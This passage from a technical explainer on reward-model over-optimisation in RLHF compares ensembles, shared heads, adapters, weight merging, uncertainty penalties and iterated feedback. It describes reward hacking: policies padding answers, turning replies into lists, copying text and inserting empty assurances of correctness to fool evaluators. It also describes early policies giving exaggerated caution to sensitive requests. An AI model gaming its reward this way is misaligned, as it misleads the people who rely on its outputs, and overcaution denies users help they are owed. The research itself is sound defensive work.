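| Replies, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Replies, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds beat those with different fine-tuning seeds whenever both used the mean. Even the best ensembles gained only 2 to 6 percentage points. The larger reward model had trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of their faults. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the 3-billion-parameter size with a prompted language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Single models again did worst on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were clearly better on summaries, but on assistant replies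 the differences between types of ensemble were not statistically significant.

PPO moved the policy much further and exposed bigger differences. The next table shows the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries at two strengths of the KL penalty. Both ensembles combine their reward models' scores by taking the mean.

| Reward-model size | KL coefficient β | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
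|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

At 3 billion parameters, weakening the penalty still improved the summaries in every case. At 770 million, it made them worse for the single model and for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, but still improved them for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. At 220 million, it made them worse for all three. Ensembles therefore delay over-optimisation but don't prevent it, and those with more varied members delay it longer. The PPO policies showed more over-optimisation when judged by PaLM 2 than when scored by the larger reward model.

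#### Faults that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked features of the policies' outputs that seemed to change as they trained policies against the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds and against each member individually.

- On the assistant task, about half of all replies turned into lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the human comparisons, about 8% of preferred replies were lists, and so were about 8% of rejected ones.
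- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Labellers had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying.
- News summaries rewarded for accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

The ensemble offered little protection because all its members scored these changes as improvements. Disagreement between members is a good sign of uncertainty for examples close to the training data, but on examples far from that data, all the members can extrapolate the same slight preference. Optimisation pushes the policy towards exactly such responses. On the news task, where short summaries easily scored well, using an ensemble barely improved even the overall results.

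### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, and that taking the minimum score generally works worse than taking the mean.

The results on taking the minimum score conflict less than they appear to. Coste and colleagues' standard reward model had only 44 million parameters, and in the noisy condition a quarter of its labels were wrong. The scores of such models vary a lot by chance, so it helps to distrust high ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. On summaries, the minimum did slightly better than the mean with 220-million-parameter models, but with 3-billion-parameter models it did worse by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 on replies. Taking the minimum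 seems to help when the members are noisy and to do more harm than good when they are accurate. In Coste and colleagues' tests, the minimum had its clearest advantage under PPO, while in best-of-n it had almost the same win rate against single models as the mean.

Their different conclusions about how much ensembles help probably have more to do with the labels. Flipping labels at random adds noise but doesn't bias the members toward any particular feature. Human comparisons contain consistent biases, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every member trained on them can learn the same bias. The simulated setting therefore has more of the kind of error that an ensemble can average away.

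The studies also measured different things. Coste and colleagues mainly checked whether the gold reward fell, which would miss a fault that the gold model shares with the smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists, lengths and copied passages directly. They also trained to approximate convergence at each KL coefficient instead of tracking reward and KL divergence during a run, because a partly trained policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its KL divergence from the reference policy. Neither study had people judge the final policies.

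### How correlation limits the benefit

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The sum of J errors has a variance made up of J terms of σ² and J(J−1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the ensemble's error:

σ²·(1/J + (J−1)ρ/J)

With ρ = 0, the variance of the average score is σ²/J, so five members cut the variance to a fifth. With ρ above zero, the variance falls toward ρσ² as J grows. The ensemble's effective size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance. It equals σ² divided by the ensemble's variance, or J / (1 + (J−1)ρ). Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to correct for respondents who resemble one another.

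| Correlation ρ | Effective size, 5 members | Effective size, 20 members | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to twenty takes four times the compute and adds the equivalent of 0.14 of an independent member. Keeping five members but reducing their correlation to 0.2 would nearly double the ensemble's effective size. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues gaining little from a fifth member and Eisenstein and colleagues gaining from members with less in common.

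*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result. It proves that as the number of members n grows, the optimal policy under the averaged reward approaches the true reward achievable with a perfect reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many members would halve it. The proof assumes that the members are independent draws from some distribution of training runs and that their average over that distribution equals the true reward. Reward models that differ only in their seeds may well be independent. But if the comparison data favour long answers, the average over all possible seeds will too, and adding members only brings the ensemble closer to that biased average. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

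*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, preprint, August 2026) connects the variance formula to best-of-n. If the ensemble's error has standard deviation s and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overstates the quality of the selected response by at most s·√(2 log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. An ensemble's benefit can therefore be expressed as additional samples. The bound for a single model choosing the best of 16 responses is the same as for five members with correlation 0.6 choosing the best of 59, or five independent members choosing the best of about a million. The bound applies to an adaptive search only if the errors stay within the same limits regardless of what the search has already found, and PPO training may well break that condition.

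Afrin and Shihab also measured the effective size of a real ensemble of four reward models from three model families. They estimated each model's error by comparing it with a separate reward model from a fourth family. The effective size was about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because any mistake in the comparison model shows up as an identical error in all four members and makes them look more alike than they are.

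### Why the members cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can never establish that a score is right, even when the members agree closely. Each member's score for a response is the response's true quality plus that member's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount h and every member's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would their mean, minimum and variance. The amount h can be different for every response, so the scores are equally compatible with a response being excellent and with all the members overrating it.

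For example, if five members all give a long answer 2.0, its true quality may be 2.0, or it may be 0.5 with a shared error of 1.5. The variance is zero either way, so a variance penalty subtracts nothing, and the minimum equals the mean. Using disagreement to choose which responses people should label misses shared errors for the same reason. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or an answer check, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

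The proof is a few lines of algebra and doesn't depend on the preprint's experiments, which are small. In one experiment, five reward models scored 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have reached about 37%. Four more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including the minimum and a variance penalty, reached between 9.2% and 10.8%, so none was measurably better than the mean. The full ensemble beat the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model that wrote the answers was correct only 3% of the time, which limits the test's ability to detect differences between methods.

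Ensemble members from different model families can still make the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. The reward came from prompted language models rather than reward models fitted to comparisons. Each evaluator was given a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose above 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

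Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators of different model families. One of the evaluators was still the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though averaging logarithms gives considerable weight to a single low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the average reward is −1.73, compared with −0.01 if all four give it 99%.

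Outside information did help. When the researchers included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. This is one experiment on a task with checkable answers, but the result agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof about what an ensemble lacks. A few trusted labels may do more to correct a shared error than adding several members to the ensemble.

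### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble needs no extra human labels, since all its members can train on the same comparisons. It does take more compute and memory than a single reward model, and the policy improves less under the cautious rules.

Using J reward models multiplies the compute for training them and for scoring the policy's responses by J. Both are usually small parts of the total, because PPO still trains only one policy and one critic, and each reward model scores a finished response in a single pass. Memory can be a tighter limit. A 6-billion-parameter reward model like InstructGPT's takes about 12 GB at two bytes per parameter, so five take about 60 GB. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* therefore puts several output layers on one shared network, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists averaging the reward models' weights into a single model as another substitute.

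Varying the pretraining seed takes far more compute. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-3, pretraining took about 740 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, which is roughly the same kind of job as training a reward model. Few developers would pretrain a model four more times to gain a few points. They could instead start the members from different existing models, but the effective size of 1.5 that Afrin and Shihab measured suggests that the members would still share much of their error. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so other researchers can at least study ensembles with different pretraining seeds without doing the pretraining themselves.

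The compute for an ensemble might instead go to one larger reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds, 3.85 billion parameters in total, had win rates of 85.0% on summaries and 79.2% on replies. A single 3-billion-parameter model had win rates of 85.3% and 77.9%. When the five smaller models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, they did worse than the large one on both tasks. So if a larger pretrained model is available, it is likely to be a better first choice than an ensemble of fine-tuned small ones. If it isn't, fine-tuning a few copies of a small model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one.

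Only the cautious rules lose improvement, because they lower scores most where members disagree, and members disagree most about unfamiliar responses, including good ones. Suppose five members all give an ordinary answer 1.0, while their scores for an unusual, better answer are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.6. The lowest of five such draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.80, so the better answer usually loses under the minimum rule. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only about 0.14 on average, so the better answer usually wins.

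The minimum also becomes a more cautious estimate as the ensemble grows. With twenty normally distributed scores, the lowest is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Adding members to an ensemble that uses the minimum can therefore make the policy worse, even if the new members are as good as the old ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests with 3-billion-parameter models on assistant replies, using members that differed in their pretraining seeds rather than only their fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 1.1 points. Switching from the mean to the minimum then lowered it by 2.4 points.

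## Cheaper ways to make one reward model cautious

Five reward models take about five times the memory and scoring compute of one. Several methods aim for the same caution with less of both, either by sharing most of a network between the ensemble's members or by using a single model. Most of them do use less, but it is less clear that they keep the ensemble's benefit, because few of the experiments include a full ensemble and hardly any compare the two at equal compute.

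### Several heads or adapters on one network

A reward model has a large network, which turns a prompt and response into a feature vector h, and a small output layer, or head, which computes the score as a weighted sum w·h. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three heads and trained the network and heads together on comparisons. During PPO, the network processed each response once, and the reward was the lowest of the three scores.

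The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads mostly prevented the fall and, averaged over three seeds, reached about the same gold reward as a full ensemble of three models. Each member of the full ensemble trained for three passes over the data, while the shared network trained for only one, so the heads needed roughly a ninth of the training compute. This is good evidence for the saving, but it comes from one dataset and one small model size.

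Heads on a shared network tend to give similar scores. For fixed features, essentially one set of weights fits the comparisons best, so heads that train for long on the same data move towards it. They differ mainly in directions that the data barely cover. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which the uncertainty from such heads was only weakly related to the model's errors.

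Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put five adapters on one model. The adapters tended to turn out alike, so the training objective also rewarded diversity, measured by stacking the five A matrices and dividing the sum of the stack's singular values by its overall size (the Frobenius norm). This ratio is 1 for two identical rows and 1.41 for two perpendicular rows of equal length. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the five scores.

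With a 7-billion-parameter model and human labels, the adapters amounted to 1.25% of the model's parameters. The diverse ensemble agreed with 72.0% of held-out labels, compared with 71.0% for plain adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. In the summarisation experiment, the policy still over-optimised when the five scores were averaged, and only penalising disagreement stopped it. The comparison was with a single reward model, so it doesn't show how much of a full ensemble's benefit the adapters keep.

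Adapters save memory but, unlike heads, little scoring time, because they change the activations inside the network and each of the five needs its own pass over every response. They may still be worth using, since *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

### Merging several models into one

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, remove the extra scoring cost altogether by averaging the reward models' weights:

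1. Start from one supervised fine-tuned model and train only a new head, leaving the rest frozen.
2. From there, fine-tune several complete reward models on the same comparisons, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. They can also start from different checkpoints of one supervised run.
3. Average each weight across the models and use the result as a single reward model.

If the models differed only in their heads, averaging their weights would give the same scores as averaging their scores, because the score w·h is linear in the head's weights w. In a deep network, the two methods give different scores. Suppose a feature affects the score through the product of two weights, which are both 1 in one model and both 0 in the other two. Averaging the scores keeps a third of the feature's effect, while averaging the weights keeps only ⅓ × ⅓, or a ninth. A feature that all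 three models learned keeps its full effect either way. Weight averaging therefore suppresses features that only one model learned more strongly, which fits Ramé and colleagues' finding that it reduces the memorisation of wrong labels.

The models need a shared starting point because different weights can compute the same function. A network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns 0 for any input. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually don't have this problem. Ramé and colleagues checked that merging two reward models gave an accuracy at least as high as the average of their accuracies, weighted by each model's share in the merge. Merging models with 70% and 72% accuracy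 equally should therefore give at least 71%.

This requirement rules out averaging the weights of models with different pretraining seeds, even though Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles from such models.

On summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, with a separate model as judge. Merging six and then ten models instead of two raised the control reward (the paper's equivalent of the gold reward) and delayed its collapse. Training still takes one run per model, though developers who search over learning rates already have those runs. Averaging checkpoints from a single run would avoid the extra runs, but it gave lower accuracy.

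Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging scores does not help with noisy labels, since every member memorises them. But Coste and colleagues found their largest gains from ensembles when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Both can be true, because members that memorise the same wrong labels will agree about those training examples, while their errors on new responses may still differ and partly cancel.

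#### Merging experts

*UMM-RM* gets its variety from a single training run by using a mixture of experts, a network with several versions of the same layer, called experts. It makes eight copies of each feed-forward layer it expands. One shared copy processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the other seven. After training on comparisons, *UMM-RM* combines the eight copies into one ordinary layer by taking a weighted average. The shared copy keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the other weights. The experts meet the condition for averaging because they all begin as identical copies.

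The experiments measured the costs directly, with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Unmerged experts | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Merged experts | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy from a four-model ensemble that averaged its scores, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model roughly matched the ensemble but took half the training time and a quarter of the scoring time. The gold reward still declined after its peak, so merging didn't remove over-optimisation. Results also depended on the shared copy's weight. At 0.1 the policy clearly exploited the reward model, and at 0.9 the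 final gold reward was the lowest of the four settings tested.

The reward models were weak, which makes improvement easier. In a separate test on human helpfulness comparisons, the single model agreed with 44.6% of labels, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model agreed with 57.6%.

### Estimating uncertainty from a single model

A single reward model's features can show how unfamiliar a response is. AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the features of the reward model's training data to build a matrix of how much the paired responses differed in each direction. The less they differed in a direction, the less certain the reward head's weight is in that direction. AdvPO then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward within the range that this uncertainty allows. It needs only one reward model, but it also needs that model's training data, which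 developers who download a reward model may not have.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the need for that data. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a version of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The worst mistake is a wrong sign, because it pushes the policy the wrong way. The method estimates how easily the sign could flip:

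1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the reward model supplies each one's features h and score.
2. For each response, the program computes the advantage A and the distance D between its features and the group's average features.
3. It divides |A| by D to get a radius Δ. This is the smallest change to the head's weights that would reverse the advantage's sign, because a change of length δ can move the advantage by at most δ·D.
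4. It sets a threshold ε so that a chosen share q of the batch has a smaller radius.
5. It multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ and updates the policy as usual.

With ε = 0.15, a response with A = 0.6 and D = 1 has a radius of 0.6 and keeps 75% of its advantage. If D is 3 instead, it keeps 25%. A response with A = 0.2 and D = 2 has a radius of 0.1, so its multiplier is −0.5 and the update pushes it in the opposite direction. The method is designed to do this often, and at q = 0.4, the best setting for the smallest policy, it reverses the sign of the advantage for 40% of responses.

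Ono and colleagues tested it with simulated labels. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above the dataset's reference answers. The ensemble uses three smaller reward models to keep its total size close to the single model's.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
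| Single reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

This experiment comes closer than the others to comparing against an ensemble at equal compute, but the ensemble's results are suspiciously poor. On the first task it left the policy worse than before training, and three full-sized reward models did no better, at 5.9%. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found that ensembles beat single models, so this result is weak evidence against ensembles in general. Ono and colleagues also had to write their own versions of AdvPO and behaviour-supported regularisation.

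SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over a single reward model in the first column mostly reflects when training stopped. At its best point during training, the policy with the single reward model reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Someone with a trusted measure of quality could therefore get most of the gain by stopping early. SignCert-PO's advantage is that it stays near its peak without such a measure during the run, although Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose q and the other settings. The lead also varied with the amount of preference data. It was 5 points with five times as many comparisons and 23 points with ten times as many, but with twenty times as many the single reward model scored 8 points higher. Each of these three results comes from one run.

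The method takes about as long per step as the single reward model (7.47 seconds against 7.54), while AdvPO takes 10.93 seconds. It still needs a KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not the method was used.

### Changing what the reward model learns or returns

InfoRM, introduced in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), is designed to keep unreliable features out of the score. The reward model compresses each response into a small internal code. Training maximises the information this code carries about which response people preferred, while minimising what it carries about the responses themselves. This should discard details that don't help predict preferences.

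The same code can be used to detect exploitation of the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the supervised model's responses in this space. Miao and colleagues measure this distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty based on this distance and use the share of extreme outliers as a warning to stop. With GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM produced better policies than a standard reward model, and the penalty improved them further.

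Other methods remove a particular fault from a finished reward model. HARVE, by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), edits only the head:

1. Collect pairs of a good response and a flawed one that shows a known fault, such as invented authority or missing caveats.
2. Keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed response.
3. Average the difference between the two responses' features. This gives a direction for the fault.
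4. Subtract from the head's weights the part that lies along that direction, or along several such directions at once.

If the head's weights are (1, 0.5) and the fault lies along the second axis, full removal gives (1, 0), and 1.25 times full removal gives (1, −0.125). The strengths chosen in the experiments were between 1.1 and 2.5 times full removal, so the edited model penalises the fault.

In tests on eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, HARVE raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response from 62% to 86% for the targeted faults. These figures are unweighted averages of the published results; the paper's summary gives a smaller average gain of 21.1 points. The better of two fine-tuning baselines reached 70%. HARVE needs no training and adds no computation to scoring, but results on fixed pairs can be poor predictors of how a policy trained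 with the reward model will behave.

The simplest change is to limit the score. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.5, capping scores at 1 cuts the probability of C, the overrated response, from 59% to 2.5% and raises the average true value from −0.28 to 0.71. But if C had deserved its score of 3, the cap would have lowered the average true value from 2.07 to 0.81. A smooth limit, such as the logistic function, avoids ties but keeps the responses in the same order, so best-of-n still picks the same one.

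### A preference for long answers in the labels

Suppose labellers overrate length, so that every 100 extra words add half a point more to the score than they should. These experiments did not deliberately introduce such a preference and then check for it, so the predictions below are based on how the methods work.

Every model in a full ensemble gives this mistaken bonus, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement can correct it. Ensembles of heads or adapters have the same problem, probably worse, because their members share more of the network. Averaging the models' weights also keeps the bonus, because it preserves what all the models have learned.

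Uncertainty from a single model doesn't help much either. Responses in comparison data often differ in length, so the effect of length is among those the data determine best. If the bonus is 0.50 per 100 words and its uncertainty is 0.05, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.45 per 100 words, however long the answer gets. SignCert-PO treats a large advantage as reliable, and padding raises the advantage. Ono and colleagues expect wordy answers to have unusual features, which would shrink their radius. But when they examined the weights, the size of the advantage varied far more than the distance between features, so the method mostly gave less weight to responses with small advantages.

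InfoRM discards features that are irrelevant to the labels, but here length is relevant. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, knowing which one is longer provides 0.03 bits of information about the label. At 80%, it provides 0.28 bits. A bottleneck may therefore drop a weak preference for length, but it is less likely to drop a strong one, which does more damage. Capping the score limits how much padding can raise it, though padding still helps any answer below the cap.

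Methods that target length directly can remove its effect on the reward. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) trains one head to capture length and another to capture the rest of the preference, and uses only the second as the reward. HARVE could do something similar, given pairs in which the reward model prefers a padded answer to a concise one. Its published legal and policy pairs would not work for this, because Liu and colleagues matched the answers' lengths to keep length from affecting the test.

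Removing the effect of length from the score also removes credit that some long answers deserve. If longer answers in the data are also better by 0.3 points per 100 words on average, the score rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and a head with no correlation to length loses all of that increase. It's impossible to tell from the labels how much of the 0.8 was deserved. That takes a separate judgment, such as asking people to compare answers of equal length or to rate padding.

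Someone also has to notice a fault before correcting it. A correction for length would not remove the rewards for lists and copied passages that Eisenstein and colleagues found. They counted such features in the policy's outputs, which takes almost no compute and can be combined with any of the methods above.

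## Collecting feedback again as the policy changes

Ensembles and most of the substitutes that need less compute work from a fixed set of comparisons. If those comparisons contain no evidence that a kind of response is bad, combining or adjusting the scores can't supply it. Iterated RLHF adds new evidence. Developers train a policy, ask people to compare its new responses, retrain the reward model on their choices, and train the policy again. This should correct the reward model where the policy exploits it. However, each round takes more labels, time and compute, and the policy may start exploiting other errors.

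### How new comparisons correct an error

The first reward model usually trains on the supervised policy's responses, so its scores become less reliable as optimisation moves the policy away from those responses. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

To measure how far a policy overfits its reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The two models may also have shared errors, which this test can't detect.

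The earlier three-response example shows why new comparisons help. The reward model gives response C a score of 3, although its true value is −1. The reference policy writes C only 1% of the time, so only about 20 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from it compare C with A or B. After optimisation at β = 0.5, the policy writes C 59% of the time, and about 485 of 1,000 new pairs make that comparison. Getting that many from the reference policy would take about 24,500 labels. If the new comparisons lower C's score to its true value, training again from the reference policy raises the average true value of the policy's responses from −0.28 to 0.75.

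The correction can also disappear. The retrained policy writes C only 0.05% of the time, so the next 1,000 pairs will include C about once. A reward model trained only on those pairs would have almost no evidence against C and could start to score it too high again.

New comparisons correct only the errors that labellers notice. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward honest answers, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would reinforce that preference.

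The question labellers are asked also matters. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses, and early policies learned to respond to anything sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. More such comparisons would not have helped much, because they contained little information about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

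### Iteration, extra labels and online training

Developers can also buy more labels for the initial policy's responses, but this improves the reward model mainly on similar responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons of responses from supervised policies. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward fell from 42% to 25% and then to 17% as the number of comparisons grew. But best-of-64 stays within about 3.2 nats of the initial policy, where comparisons of that policy's responses are most useful, and reinforcement learning often moves much further away.

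The word "online" has two meanings here. PPO is online in the usual reinforcement-learning sense because it trains on responses that the current policy generates. But the reward model normally stays fixed, so new responses add no information about what people prefer. Bai and colleagues use "online" to mean repeatedly retraining the reward model and policy on new human comparisons. Online versions of DPO also use new comparisons, but without a separate reward model.

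### Evidence from the early systems

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the results were worse and sometimes strange. In the Atari game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries only by collecting comparisons during training. But running labelling and training together made the software much more complex, and they often discovered drops in label quality only after a run finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise.

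Bai and colleagues collected feedback in batches for 52-billion-parameter models. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward models and policies roughly once a week, each time adding the new comparisons to the old ones. They trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the previous one. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they also showed labellers responses from several versions at once.

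Their helpfulness data came from three sources:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model
- 52,000 comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16
- 22,000 comparisons of responses from the successive RLHF policies

The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices between responses from the initial model, 70% of those between best-of-n responses, and 67% of those between responses from the RLHF policies. As the responses improved, the differences between them became harder to judge.

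Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the first two sources, and the weekly policies had higher Elo scores. Bai and colleagues warn that the weekly policies also had about 20% more training data and better settings. To control for this, they trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's reward model used only comparisons of the initial model's responses, while the other's used about 15,000 comparisons from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so extra data and better settings can't explain the whole improvement.

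The controlled comparison doesn't show how much the weekly rounds added. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require repeated policy training, and Bai and colleagues think their labellers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more reliable. The Elo gains during training also did not match the reward model's predictions, so retraining had not made the reward model's scores fully reliable.

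Meta used a similar cycle for its Llama 2 chat models, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues described in *Llama 2* (2023). Labellers supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta fine-tuned the early versions on responses selected by best-of-n sampling and introduced PPO later. Before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's responses because the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on unfamiliar responses.

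One version of Llama 2 was trained only on samples from the version before it and got worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming verse. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions helped. These samples were used to train the policy, not the reward model, but for either one the newest data alone may leave out something an earlier round covered. The versions also differed in the amount of data and the training method, so their overall improvement is by itself weak evidence that new comparisons help.

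### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the cycle under controlled conditions using the gold-model method, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained between rounds had 70 million or 160 million.

Each of the four rounds went like this:

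1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the simulated labeller chose between them.
2. A new reward model trained for five passes over the selected comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained model.
3. A policy trained for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001.
4. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts.

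That KL coefficient is 200 times smaller than InstructGPT's, though coefficients for different reward models aren't directly comparable. The weak penalty let policies move more than 200 nats from the supervised model, far enough for severe over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

The table shows the three choices they studied.

| Choice | Options | Most robust option |
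|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | Only the newest; all of them; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All of them |
| Which reward models to use | Only the newest; the mean or minimum score from all rounds; a model with averaged weights | No clear advantage over the newest with small models |
| Where to start the policy | Supervised model; latest policy; a weighted average of the latest policy and its own starting point | Supervised model |

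#### Which comparisons to keep

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances under all three ways of choosing data. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and ensuring that each prompt appeared exactly once made little further difference.

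The setup that used only the newest comparisons gives the clearest evidence for iteration. In every round, its reward model trained on comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the policy started from the supervised model. The fourth round still did much better than the first. Since the training set didn't grow, the improvement must have come mostly from which responses the labeller compared.

Pooling the data provides both this benefit and more labels, because the fourth reward model trains on four times as many comparisons. A fair test would also train a reward model on comparisons for 4,000 prompts, all using the supervised policy's responses. Without that test, we can't tell how much of pooling's advantage comes from variety and how much from quantity. Quantity may matter a lot here, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little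 better than guessing. Wolf and colleagues' first reward model may therefore have been unusually easy to improve.

#### Whether to keep old reward models

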